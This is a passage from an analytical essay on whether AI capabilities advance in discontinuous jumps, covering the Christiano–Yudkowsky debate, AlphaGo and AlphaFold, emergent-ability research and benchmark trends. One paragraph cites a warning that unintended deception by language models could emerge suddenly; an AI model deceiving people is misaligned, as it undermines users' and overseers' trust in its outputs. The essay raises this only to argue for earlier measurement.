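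Yudkowsky objected that Elo was the obvious measure and that somebody might have chosen stones afterwards because they made the result look predictable. Christiano replied that he was using a stone as a fixed number of Elo points and that his graph of past progress dated from 2014. But he then redid the calculation and found a bigger jump. The best version was about 3,200 points above the programs of 2012. At 200 points a year, that was 16 years of progress in five, or 11 years ahead of schedule. He subtracted at least two years for hardware and some more because self-play exaggerates rating differences, which left seven to nine years. His final guess was about ten, and he agreed that this was "just a lot bigger than 5".

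So Christiano's first impression had been too low by half, and Yudkowsky was right to press him. But this didn't change Christiano's view of AI, because he didn't think Go resembled the fields that matter. He expects big jumps to become much rarer as a technology attracts more money and people. In a later exchange, he and Yudkowsky discussed the two claims behind this expectation. Christiano is surprised by giant jumps in fields where many people are making steady progress, and he thinks a field worth a lot of money will usually have many people working on it. Before AlphaGo, not many people were making steady progress on Go.

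Yudkowsky thinks this misunderstands how technology produces results. In an earlier 2021 conversation with Christiano, he said that AlphaGo added very little to existing AI technology yet broke the trend in Go. He thinks a system with 95% of the necessary ideas may have far less than 95% of the final ability. He added that the same could happen with general AI, whose immediate predecessor may be a project that hardly anyone is working on. Christiano accepted that his own view depends on this being wrong. He expects anything that leads to world-changing AI to have had far more work behind it than language models had in 2021.

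AlphaGo doesn't settle the disagreement between Christiano and Yudkowsky, because both accept that a jump can happen in a neglected area, though they differ over how likely it was. Christiano said that nobody could win much by pointing to isolated events to which he had given a 10% probability. If Yudkowsky would have given such an event 20%, its occurrence favours his view by two to one, and about six similar areas without a jump would cancel out that evidence. Christiano would find it much harder to explain a jump in an area where many capable groups had been working for years.

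### Where the game methods went next

If AlphaGo Zero's method was a powerful shared cause, programs based on it should have produced jumps in other areas. The most direct descendant is MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019. AlphaZero needed the rules of a game to look ahead, but MuZero learns a model of what follows each action and searches with that, so in principle it can work where nobody can write the rules down.

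MuZero matched AlphaZero at the board games and also played Atari video games. I would not call its Atari result a clear break with the trend, because its median score was only slightly above the previous best. According to a note to the conversation between Christiano and Yudkowsky, MuZero also still needed 20 billion frames of practice, which is more than ten years of play at the console's normal speed.

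Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed sharply about EfficientZero, a 2021 program that built on MuZero. It learned Atari games from about two hours of play each, and its average score was 2.7 times the previous best for programs with so little practice. Yudkowsky at first thought that this falsified Christiano's view. Christiano argued that the right measure was not the score but how much more practice earlier programs would have needed to match it. One estimate was about four times as much.

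Christiano agreed about the unit but not the conclusion. An academic program, SPR, had already been better than MuZero at learning from little practice, and EfficientZero combined SPR's more detailed predictions with MuZero's search. Christiano guessed that the practice needed had fallen fourfold in one year, twofold in the next and fourfold again with EfficientZero. At the average rate of the first two years, the last fourfold gain would have taken about a year and four months. It took one year, so EfficientZero was only about four months ahead of the trend. If the true gain was tenfold, it was a little over a year ahead. Christiano said he would have been more surprised if DeepMind had already tried hard on the same problem and failed.

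AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, reached the level of the top human players in 2019. Players can't see the whole map and must act in real time, which makes the game much more like ordinary life than Go. AlphaStar practised against versions of itself, but it did not use AlphaZero's tree search and it began by imitating human games. According to the 2023 review of the foom debate, this is slight evidence for Hanson. OpenAI's program for the game Dota 2 learned from self-play, with rewards that its designers had shaped by hand, although the review says it needed human data. There was no good scale for earlier StarCraft programs, so we can't calculate how far AlphaStar was ahead of them.

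AlphaProof, which DeepMind announced in 2024, applied AlphaZero's approach to mathematics. It searches for proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step, and learns from the proofs it finds. Together with a separate geometry program, it solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad and finished one point short of a gold medal, although it took up to three days on some problems. The result probably came earlier than most forecasts predicted, but there are too few earlier scores to say by how many years. In 2025, language models from DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores by writing proofs in ordinary language.

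Formal mathematics, like Go, has exact rules and an infallible way to judge results. The method's clearest success outside games was in formal mathematics, which is what we would expect if those features were essential. None of these programs provides a well-measured case of the method causing a large jump in a field that lacks them.

### Protein structure prediction

AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, is a stronger candidate for a second jump. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape, and biologists had tried for fifty years to work out that shape from the sequence of amino acids. Since 1994, a contest called CASP has tested their methods every two years. The organisers hand out the sequences of proteins with unpublished structures, and the judges score the predictions without knowing who made them.

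The main score, GDT_TS, measures how much of the predicted chain lies close to its true position:

GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) ÷ 4

P₁ is the percentage of amino acids within one ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) of the right place, P₂ the percentage within two, and so on. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021) write in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* that a score of about 20 is largely random, 50 means the overall shape is right, and above 80 the details are increasingly right too. The hardest targets have no detectable relation to any known structure, and *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* calls this the "free modeling" category.

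Scores on hard targets in protein structure prediction barely rose for about ten years after the early 2000s. Researchers then learned to identify positions in a protein that are probably touching by finding ones that tend to mutate together across related species. From about 2016, neural networks made much better use of this evolutionary evidence.

The first AlphaFold won the 2018 contest, CASP13. The best scores on hard targets rose from around 40 in 2016 to over 60. Mohammed AlQuraishi, who also competed, wrote in *AlphaFold @ CASP13* that DeepMind's gain was about 1.8 times the average gain per round from 2012 to 2016. Rounds are two years apart, so DeepMind made 3.6 years of progress in two, which put it only 1.6 years ahead of the trend. The second-placed group's gain almost exactly matched the average. AlphaFold gave the best prediction for only about a third of the targets, and Lupas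 and colleagues call its performance "more incremental than transformational".

AlphaFold 2 was far ahead of every other entrant at CASP14 in 2020. Its median score over all targets was 92.4. On the hardest targets it usually scored above 80, while the best predictions from other groups scored below 60. One judge said the unidentified team had either come close to solving the problem or cheated. To check, Lupas and colleagues supplied a protein whose structure they had failed to determine for almost a decade. AlphaFold 2's prediction scored about 80, against about 55 for the next best groups, and was good enough for Lupas and colleagues to solve the structure from measurements they already had.

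The size of the jump in years depends heavily on which earlier trend we extend. Suppose AlphaFold 2 typically scored 85 on the hardest targets, 25 points above the 2018 level. The table shows its lead over three versions of the earlier trend.

| Trend that we extend | Points a year | AlphaFold 2's lead |
|---|---|---|
| The near-flat decade, taken generously | 1 | 23 years |
| 2012 to 2016, from AlQuraishi's estimate | about 5.6 | 2.5 years |
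| 2016 to 2018, including the first AlphaFold | 10 | half a year |

These figures are rough because the sources average over slightly different sets of predictions, but AlQuraishi's 2018 forecast supports the middle one. He wrote that the average score might reach about 85 in four years if the pace including AlphaFold continued, though he saw no real reason to expect that without new ideas. The average reached that level in two years.

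AlphaFold 2's lead over its competitors is easier to interpret than its lead over the trend. *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* notes that other groups had also made major improvements by 2020. These groups had largely the same public data and had learned from the first AlphaFold, but were still more than 20 points behind AlphaFold 2 on the hardest targets. AlphaFold 2 was a real jump on a measure that many capable people had worked on for 26 years.

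The jump in usefulness was larger than the jump in score. In his conversation with Christiano, Yudkowsky said that the first AlphaFold foreshadowed the second, but only the second was good enough to start replacing other ways of determining structures. Raising the score from 60 to 85 turns a prediction with roughly the right shape into a usable model. Gradual progress in accuracy can therefore suddenly change what people do with the predictions.

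A jump in AI does not always bring faster progress afterwards. Unlike the first AlphaGo, AlphaFold 2 did not lead to a long run of rapid gains on the same measure. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* reports a small improvement for single proteins between 2020 and 2022 and almost none in 2024, probably because predictions were already about as close to experimental results as they could get. In *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough*, couteiral also argues that the breakthrough did not start a run of further advances the way the transistor did.

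### How much AlphaFold owed to Go

DeepMind built both AlphaFold and AlphaGo, but the two systems had few methods in common. According to *Deep learning methods in protein structure prediction*, the first AlphaFold used a very deep residual network, trained on about 29,000 proteins, to predict the distances between amino acids. AlphaGo Zero also used residual networks, but DeepMind had not invented them. AlQuraishi notes that an academic group led by Jinbo Xu had already applied them to proteins. Xu had also published a method for predicting distances a few weeks before the 2018 results.

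DeepMind's most useful new idea in 2018 was to keep the whole range of likely distances, rather than only the most likely one as Xu did, and turn it into a smooth function whose lowest point was the predicted shape. AlQuraishi thought this resembled earlier DeepMind work on learning by trial and error but did not know whether the two were connected. AlphaFold did not play games against itself or use tree search.

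AlphaFold 2 had even less in common with the Go systems. Its designers replaced the main network with attention modules, which came from language processing, and trained the whole system together to predict the final structure. If another area of AI helped cause the jump in protein structure prediction, it was language processing more than games.

The result gives some support to both sides of the foom debate. AlphaFold relied on decades of expensive laboratory work, the kind of accumulated knowledge that Hanson thought AI would need. It could not have learned biology from scratch the way AlphaGo Zero learned Go. But its designers discarded much of the elaborate folding software that experts had built. Lupas and colleagues suspect that removing human bias was one reason for its success, which is close to what Yudkowsky said about Go.

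Go and proteins clearly had DeepMind in common. AlQuraishi guessed that half of the 2018 improvement came from simple ideas and half from sophisticated engineering, and he thought the team found those ideas partly because it could try many designs quickly. He also warned that DeepMind's entry into the field was a one-time event. This is the spending explanation again, extended to a second field. A laboratory with unusual skill and resources can produce a jump in one field and then in another. Its arrival is a local event in each field, but success in the first makes success in the second more likely.

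Christiano's account explains the jump in protein prediction less easily than the jump in Go. Scientists had worked on protein prediction for decades, and governments had spent billions of dollars on the underlying data, so the problem was not neglected. But much of that money paid for determining structures in laboratories, and academic prediction groups were small compared with DeepMind. Whether the field was crowded depends on whether we count scientists, money or large engineering teams. Christiano's rule needs a definition of "crowded" that people agree on before the next jump.

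### Language models took another route

The most general AI systems since AlphaGo Zero have been language models, which acquired their abilities in nearly the opposite way, starting by learning to predict a vast amount of human writing. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* points out that developers choose the mixture of text very carefully, and that Google's report on its PaLM 2 model credits 18 people for work on data, more than it credits for work on the model's architecture. The review concludes that if language models turn out to be more relevant to general AI than AlphaGo Zero was, accumulated human knowledge may matter a lot, as Hanson had said.

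Yudkowsky instead stressed that GPT-3 had a simpler design and handled a wider range of tasks than he had expected in the original debate, so reality was again further from Hanson's position than his own view had been. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, drew the same parallel in a comment on MIRI's post. GPT-3 used a standard design and a lot of computing power, beat some specialised programs without extra training, and improved on GPT-2 mainly by being bigger. He later judged that GPT-3 had been a year or two ahead of everyone else's models.

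The review reports finding no clear prediction by Yudkowsky in the original debate that simple designs would work across many fields. It credits Hanson with expecting computing power to matter greatly, while Yudkowsky had thought that a mind of roughly human ability could run on an ordinary desktop computer of 2008. Language models therefore support each of them only in part, Yudkowsky on simplicity and Hanson on knowledge and computing power.

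One of Hanson's successful predictions supports the AlphaZero argument. He predicted that AI designs would converge and that improvements would spread easily between projects. According to the review, he was right, since a better transformer, the kind of network behind language models, could also help with speech and images. Easy sharing makes it harder for one laboratory to stay far ahead, which was Hanson's main concern. But it also means that one advance can reach many areas at once, so someone can reject foom entirely and still expect jumps to spread.

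This also suggests how to set *r*. AlphaGo Zero's combination of self-play and search has worked best where rules are exact and results are easy to check. For such fronts, an *r* of about 0.5 seems reasonable, which raises the firm prior's estimate from 2% to 3%. For other fronts, 0.1 to 0.25 seems more defensible, which raises it only to between 2.2% and 2.5%. Even there, *r* should not be zero, because neural networks and DeepMind's engineering skill did carry over to proteins. A jump in a general method such as the transformer would justify a higher *r* for most fronts than a jump in Go does.

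## Why single tasks can jump while overall ability rises smoothly

Jumps in language models are hard to count because a single model attempts hundreds of tasks. If a larger model manages thirty tasks that the previous one failed, that could be counted as thirty jumps or as one. Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether such jumps are real, and their evidence helps show what we can infer about other tasks from a jump on one.

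### Tasks that seemed to switch on

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. As model size increased, scores on such a task stayed near chance, then rose steeply past some threshold. The paper mostly measures size by training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Compute tends to grow with the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model.

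Three-digit addition is a well-known example of a jump. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) reports that a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. On a test of word meaning called Word in Context, even the largest version of GPT-3 did no better than chance. Its developers suspected that the model's design was the cause and suggested building a different kind of model. Google's PaLM later beat chance with much the same design and about eight times the training compute.

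Many of the examples come from BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. About 450 researchers contributed to it, including the author of *Artificial Scientific Discovery* (2024), a thesis that summarises the results. Tasks that relied on knowledge or memory improved gradually, while those with several steps or unforgiving scoring tended to show sudden breakthroughs. Two of Wei's co-authors sorted 210 BIG-bench tasks by hand, and their lists give these totals:

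| How scores changed with model size | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Rose smoothly | 58 |
| Near chance until GPT-3 or LaMDA (an earlier Google model) | 25 |
| Near chance until PaLM | 42 |
| No model beat chance | 45 |
| Other, such as too noisy to judge | 40 |

By this count, 67 tasks, or almost a third, were emergent. The sorting was partly subjective. Wei's co-authors listed a task about the periodic table as smooth, although Berti and colleagues report that the BIG-bench researchers had cited it as an example of a breakthrough. Even so, if we treat each narrow task as a separate area, jumps are common, and another should hardly surprise us.

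These graphs plot scores against compute, so a steep rise on one of them can still be gradual over time. Suppose an ability goes from nothing to near-mastery over a tenfold increase in compute. If the compute behind the largest models grows fourfold a year and laboratories release new models often, the rise takes about 20 months. If a laboratory goes straight from the smaller size to the larger, the ability seems to the public to appear all at once. The largest GPT-3 model used nearly fourteen times as much compute as the next largest, so any ability that developed between those sizes looked sudden.

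### How scoring can create a jump

Suppose a problem takes ten steps and a model gets credit only if all ten are right. If each step is equally likely to be right and mistakes are independent, the chance of getting credit is the per-step accuracy raised to the tenth power.

| Accuracy on each step | Whole answers right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
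| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Raising per-step accuracy from 50% to 80% adds only 11 points to the score, but raising it from 80% to 95% adds another 49. A small test makes the contrast sharper because it can fail to detect slight ability. On a hundred questions, a model with 50% per-step accuracy has a 91% chance of getting none right.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that scoring of this kind had produced many of the reported jumps. Language models write in tokens, which are words, parts of words or digits. Suppose the chance *p* of getting one token right rises smoothly with the number of parameters *N*:

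p = exp(−(N ÷ c)^α)

where *c* is positive and α is negative. For an answer of *L* tokens, two ways of scoring the same output then give very different curves:

chance that the whole answer is right ≈ p^L

expected number of wrong tokens ≈ L × (1 − p)

As *p* rises, the number of wrong tokens falls linearly, but the chance of a perfect answer stays close to zero and then rises sharply. The rise is steeper for longer answers.

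"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether the choice of scoring method can produce sudden jumps in performance, using GPT-3 models that multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. Under exact scoring, which gives no credit for partly correct answers, performance on longer answers jumped with model size. Scoring the same outputs by the number of wrong tokens showed smooth improvement. With more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance under exact scoring.

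The jumps that Wei catalogued in BIG-bench appeared under only four of 39 scoring rules, and more than 92% of them appeared under just two, exact matching and multiple choice. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the smooth tasks used the same two rules. If nearly every task used them, nearly every jump would appear under them whatever its cause.

Rescoring gives stronger evidence. Schaeffer and colleagues took multiple-choice tasks on which LaMDA had jumped and rescored them with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared. For a yes-or-no question, this score is the squared gap between 1 and the probability that the model assigned to the right answer. The researchers also made image-recognition networks that improved smoothly appear to jump, by giving them credit only for classifying a whole set of images correctly. This shows that scoring can produce an apparent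 jump, but not that it produced any particular jump in language models. The researchers acknowledge that large language models may still have emergent abilities.

### Jumps that survived

Wei and colleagues had already considered the scoring explanation. For six emergent tasks, they measured cross-entropy loss, which falls as a model gives the right answer a higher probability. The loss was falling on all six while the ordinary score was still near chance, so the score did not show real progress. But on three of them, the loss also began to fall faster at about the model size where the score began to rise sharply.

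They also found that three tasks still jumped under measures that gave partial credit, such as BLEU and ROUGE, which compare a model's text with a reference answer. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues show that both measures can change very sharply when the error rate changes slightly. Berti and colleagues cite a jump in French-to-English translation as one that persists under continuous scoring, but that jump was also measured with BLEU.

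Berti and colleagues also object to scoring answers by counting wrong tokens. If the correct sum is 9724 and a model answers 2724, one token is wrong but the answer is off by 7,000. Their objection is fair if we want to know whether the model can add. But a score that reflects gradual progress is more useful for predicting how the next model will do than one that stays at zero.

More convincing replies use properly continuous measures. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du and colleagues, 2024) tracked models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters through training. Berti and colleagues report that scores on two sets of exam questions still jumped under the Brier score, which had removed LaMDA's jumps. The improvement began once a model's general loss on its training text fell below a certain level, whatever the model's size. Berti and colleagues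 also describe how Gu and others mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text. If the biographies made up too small a share of the text, a model memorised almost none of them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. Above a threshold share, it began to learn them, and the change showed in a continuous measure of loss.

### The luck of a training run

Researchers usually train only one model of each size, so they can't easily tell a size threshold from a lucky run. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small networks of different sizes to add long numbers. Networks of the same size differed only in their random starting point and the order of their training examples. The researchers trained them on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit ones. At many sizes, some networks did well and others did badly,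 with few in between.

As the networks grew, the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. But the share of successful runs and the average score rose gradually, apart from a sudden change when the networks first became deep enough to learn the task. The runs still fell into two groups under a continuous measure of error, so each run either learned the skill or didn't.

The researchers saw a similar split on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. They made 80 copies of a language model with half a billion parameters, randomised the final layers of each copy differently, and retrained the copies on news text mixed with exam questions. With 5% exam questions, most copies scored near zero because they failed to give a valid answer. With 10%, one group stayed near zero and another scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. With more than 20%, all 80 copies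 learned to answer in the right format. Part of a jump on MMLU may therefore come from learning how to answer multiple-choice questions rather than learning history or law.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines what changes inside a model during such a jump. The researchers used the open Pythia models in five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs of each. One task was to continue a repeated sequence. The probability a model gave the right token stayed tiny for much of training, then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next. Over the same interval, some of the model's attention heads, the components that select which earlier tokens to use, settled into a pattern suited to the task. When the researchers transplanted those patterns into the earlier copy, it immediately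 gained most of the ability.

This is good evidence that networks can learn a skill abruptly, because the measure was continuous and the transplant tested the cause. But the largest of these models has only about 1/400 as many parameters as GPT-3, and continuing a sequence is much simpler than most work people want AI to do.

Researchers still disagree about how much of this applies to large models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, argues that scoring or mixtures of tasks partly explain many reported jumps, while some reflect real transitions. According to Berti and colleagues, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell argue in *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) that scores alone, whether they change abruptly or smoothly, cannot show that an ability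 is emergent, and that researchers must also identify a new mechanism inside the network that accounts for it. Someone who only wants to forecast scores doesn't need to identify the mechanism, but knowing it would help to show which other tasks depend on it.

### A hundred jumps can make a smooth average

Real jumps on single tasks are entirely compatible with smooth progress overall. Imagine a hundred tasks that AI systems will learn over the next ten years. On each one, the score is 0% until some date and 100% afterwards, and the dates fall at random across the decade. Every task has the sharpest jump possible, yet

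average score = number of tasks already learned ÷ total number of tasks

so the average rises by about ten points a year. How smooth it looks depends on how many tasks it includes.

| Tasks in the average | Expected rise in a year | Typical variation in that rise (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 points | 30 points |
| 10 | 10 points | 9.5 points |
| 100 | 10 points | 3 points |
| 1,000 | 10 points | 0.9 points |

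The average of ten tasks will often stay flat for a year and then rise by twenty points, while the average of a thousand rises in nearly a straight line. If the jumps cluster around the middle of the decade, the average follows an S-shaped curve, which is still smooth.

In one of Baherwani and colleagues' experiments, a small network had to work out 16 output digits, each by its own rule. Its total error fell in visible steps when it learned individual rules. A large language model's loss depends on many more skills, and Wei and colleagues note that it has fallen smoothly as compute grew by more than seven orders of magnitude. Schaeffer and colleagues discuss a hypothesis by Michaud and others that connects these findings. It holds that language consists of many separate skills and that networks learn them one at a time. The smooth loss alone can't confirm this, because it would also be smooth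 if every skill improved gradually.

Most benchmarks average results over hundreds of questions, which makes jumps less likely. Berti and colleagues describe a study by Sun and Wang of 12 benchmarks, six run on 1,186 models and six on 4,569. None showed the sharp transition that Wei had described, although progress was uneven and sometimes reversed. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) fitted smooth S-shaped curves to the best scores that models achieved for a given amount of compute. On four of six benchmarks, curves fitted to earlier models also described later ones well. Mathematics was an exception because the best attainable scores kept rising over time.

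The averaging argument, like Hanson's comparison of AI to a national economy, fails if many advances arrive together. Suppose 30 of the hundred tasks need the same missing skill, while the other 70 are still solved on separate dates. The average normally rises by seven points a year. When a laboratory finds the missing skill, the average rises by 30 points at once, which is more than four years of normal progress.

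### What one task's jump predicts

Suppose the hundred tasks form twenty families of five, and all five tasks in a family need the same skill. When one task jumps, the other four jump with it, though each has less than a 1% chance of jumping in an ordinary month. A forecaster who sees one task jump can therefore infer that the rest of its family has jumped too, but learns nothing about the other 95 tasks. The average rises by five points, which is half a year of normal progress, and then continues rising at roughly its old rate.

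Arithmetic fits this picture quite well. GPT-3 began to do three-digit addition and subtraction at about 2 × 10²² training operations, and sums with four or five digits at about fourteen times that. On a similar BIG-bench arithmetic task, LaMDA's accuracy jumped at roughly five times the compute that GPT-3 had needed. Someone who had seen GPT-3's jump would have been right to expect one in LaMDA, and on longer sums too. Longer sums come later because, as in the ten-step example, they need higher accuracy on each step.

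Similarity of subject is a poor guide to whether two tasks will jump together. Wei and colleagues found no clear trend in which types of task were emergent. In BIG-bench, performance rose smoothly on a simple arithmetic task and jumped on an arithmetic task with modified rules, while no model beat chance on multistep arithmetic. A jump is more likely to carry over between tasks that need the same skill, the same number of steps or the same answer format. If a model's MMLU score jumps because it has learned to choose among lettered options, its scores on other multiple-choice tests should rise too, but there is no reason to expect it to get better at writing programs.

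PaLM suggests that the families are not always small. Excluding tasks that Wei's co-authors couldn't classify, GPT-3 and LaMDA had left 87 tasks at chance, and PaLM did better than chance on 42 of them. Compute can't be the whole reason, because a PaLM model with less training compute and under half as many parameters as either GPT-3 or LaMDA beat chance on 14 tasks where both were near chance. Wei and colleagues suggest that this model may have had better training data, with more code and more languages. Better data is a shared cause that can raise scores on many tasks in a single release. How much the average rises depends on how much each task improves, and beating chance may mean a gain of only a few points.

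A forecaster who sees a jump on one task should check whether other tasks improved too. If many unrelated tasks improved in the same model, a shared cause is likely, and the average across tasks may have jumped as well. If sixty other tasks did not improve, that is some evidence against a cause common to all of them. The jump alone doesn't distinguish these cases, so it is no reason to expect the average to jump.

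### When a single threshold matters

The average, or another broad measure of ability, is more useful for judging whether AI as a whole is about to leap ahead, while a single task matters more to people whose plans depend on it. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) makes the related argument that the scoring dispute is partly about what counts as mastering a task, not only about a score's mathematical form.

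All-or-nothing scoring makes sense when a partly correct result is useless. A proof with one false step is invalid, and a program that handles a ten-step payment without supervision is no use if it usually gets a step wrong. If its accuracy on each step rises from 80% to 95%, the share of payments it completes correctly rises from 11% to 60%, which is a real jump for the company that wants to run it. AlphaFold 2 crossed a similar threshold. But when a person checks and corrects the output, as an editor does with a translation, partly correct results are useful too, so the benefit grows gradually.

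Thresholds also matter when one ability is dangerous on its own. Wei and colleagues warn that risks could emerge in the same way as abilities, and mention unintended deception and the synthesis of harmful content. A model that can suddenly guide someone through every step of making a weapon is dangerous even if its average score rose as expected. Measuring accuracy on each step would give earlier warning than recording only complete successes.

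AGI is also an all-or-nothing milestone, if it means matching people on every task. In the model of a hundred tasks with separate dates, a system doesn't reach AGI until it can do the last task. Just before then, its average score is already 99%, after ten years of steady progress. People who tracked only the milestone would see a sudden jump, although the last task raised the average by just one percentage point.

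## Whether AI benchmarks have jumped together since 2024

Since 2024, companies have released new language models every few weeks, and researchers have run many of them on the same few dozen benchmarks. These results test the AlphaZero argument better than Go and proteins do. If jumps spread from one area to others, a model that jumps ahead on one benchmark should usually jump ahead on others, and a score that combines many benchmarks should jump too.

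### How closely scores move together

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the rest. Epoch AI compared about fifteen benchmarks in pairs using rank correlation, which is 1 if two tests put the models in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The median was 0.73. The correlation was apparently a little higher for pairs from the same category, such as two maths tests (0.79), than for pairs from different categories (0.68), though Epoch AI's notes on its method reverse these two figures.

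The figure of 0.73 does not measure *r*, the correlation between jump rates on different fronts. Suppose eight models come out in turn. On a programming test, scores rise slightly with each model, apart from a leap from 20% to 70% at the third. On a vision test, the same leap comes at the seventh. The models rank in the same order on both tests, so the rank correlation is 1, even though the two jumps are unrelated. Epoch AI also warns that some benchmarks cover models from 2019 to 2025, and that models released so far apart will rank the same way on almost any test. To find out whether jumps coincide, we would have to correlate the gains from one model to the next after removing the average gain.

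Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to benchmark scores. This method finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible, then the next best sum, and so on. The first sum accounted for about half of the variation. It gave positive and fairly similar weights to benchmarks in science, programming and maths, so it works as a measure of general capability. Similarly, one component typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in people's scores on mental tests.

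I would not read too much into that half. Most models lack scores on most benchmarks, and Epoch AI filled each gap using the five most similar models, which builds in some agreement. The analysis also treats everything outside the first component and a borderline second one as noise, so it would count a jump by one model on one benchmark as noise.

Models score high on the second component if they are good at long tasks on a computer and weak at vision and maths. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the name "Claudiness". Epoch AI uses this component to weigh two explanations for why benchmarks rise together. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives all the benchmark scores, and developers can raise them only by improving that ability. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on them all at once because customers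 want them all.

The AlphaZero argument is much stronger in the deep world, where a real jump on one benchmark would mean a jump on nearly all of them. In the contingent world, a jump would mostly reflect what a company had been working on. Epoch AI took Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on programming and its models had not become exceptional at advanced maths.

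According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, Claude Opus 4.5 was still scoring below 10% on those problems in early 2026. Claude Fable 5, released in June, scored 88%, compared with about 75% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. We can't tell from these scores whether Anthropic focused its training on maths or the model's maths improved along with its other abilities.

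Researchers disagree on how many abilities the scores reflect. The *ADELE technical blog* cites one analysis that found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) and another that found a single general factor. It attributes the disagreement partly to test sets that cover too few kinds of ability.

### Reasoning models as a shared cause

In September 2024, OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. Developers train such models with reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check:

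1. The model receives a problem, such as a sum with a known result or a piece of code that has to pass certain tests. It writes many separate attempts, each with its working.
2. A program marks each attempt 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. Training makes the successful attempts more probable and the failed ones less probable.

In a common version of the method, the strength of the push on attempt *i* is

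pushᵢ = rᵢ − r̄

where rᵢ is the mark for that attempt and r̄ is the average mark for all attempts at the same problem. If four attempts out of sixteen succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success gets a push of +0.75 and each failure −0.25. If all sixteen fail, every push is zero and the model learns nothing. The method therefore needs problems that are hard for the model but not hopeless.

This gives language models exact verdicts and almost unlimited practice, both of which helped AlphaGo Zero. We should expect the biggest gains in maths and programming, where programs can check answers with little computation. But the models may also pick up habits that help with other problems, such as checking a step or giving up on an approach that isn't working.

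Epoch AI's Capabilities Index shows the effect on many fronts together. It gives each model a number *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is then

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

This curve is S-shaped. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and a larger *a* makes scores rise from low to high over a narrower range of ability. Epoch AI fits all these numbers jointly to the known scores, on a scale that puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

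According to Epoch AI, the best score on the index rose by only about 6 points a year among models without this training, against 14 among reasoning models. On 12 September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, Epoch's trend line for reasoning models was at 137.3 and its line for other models was at 132.6. The gap of 4.7 points equals about nine months of progress at the slower rate.

When the first two o1 models were released, nobody could have been sure that the trend had broken. The better of the two, o1-mini, scored 136.6, which was within the 90% interval for a new record under Epoch AI's older trend. The full o1 model followed in December with 142.7, which was clearly outside the interval and 8.4 points above the older trend, or 1.3 years ahead of it. This was a small discontinuity by AI Impacts' standards, but it was in an aggregate of many benchmarks, and much faster progress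 followed it.

In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI reported that the index's growth sped up by 90% in April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15. That was five months before anyone released a reasoning model. The method may explain the early date, because it looks for a single point at which progress speeds up and fits a line that can bend there but not jump. If scores jump, the line has to bend before the jump to reach the higher scores after it. If we extend Epoch AI's two later trend lines, they cross in early February 2024. The April date is therefore weak evidence that something other than reasoning models started the acceleration, particularly as Epoch AI's estimates for models from before 2023 are very uncertain.

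The acceleration also appears in METR's time horizons. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs a model on the same tasks, and fits the curve

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β(log H − log t)))

where *t* is how long the task takes a person and β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon, *H*, is the length at which the chance is 50%. Epoch AI found that growth in horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024, less than half the acceleration in the index. When the index was launched, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon. At that exchange rate, 8 points a year means a doubling every seven and a half months, and 14 points a year means one every four and a quarter.

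METR also found, in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), that time horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks but were growing at a similar rate. Self-driving improved more slowly. Similar growth rates at very different levels are roughly what we would expect if a general cause were acting on areas with different starting points.

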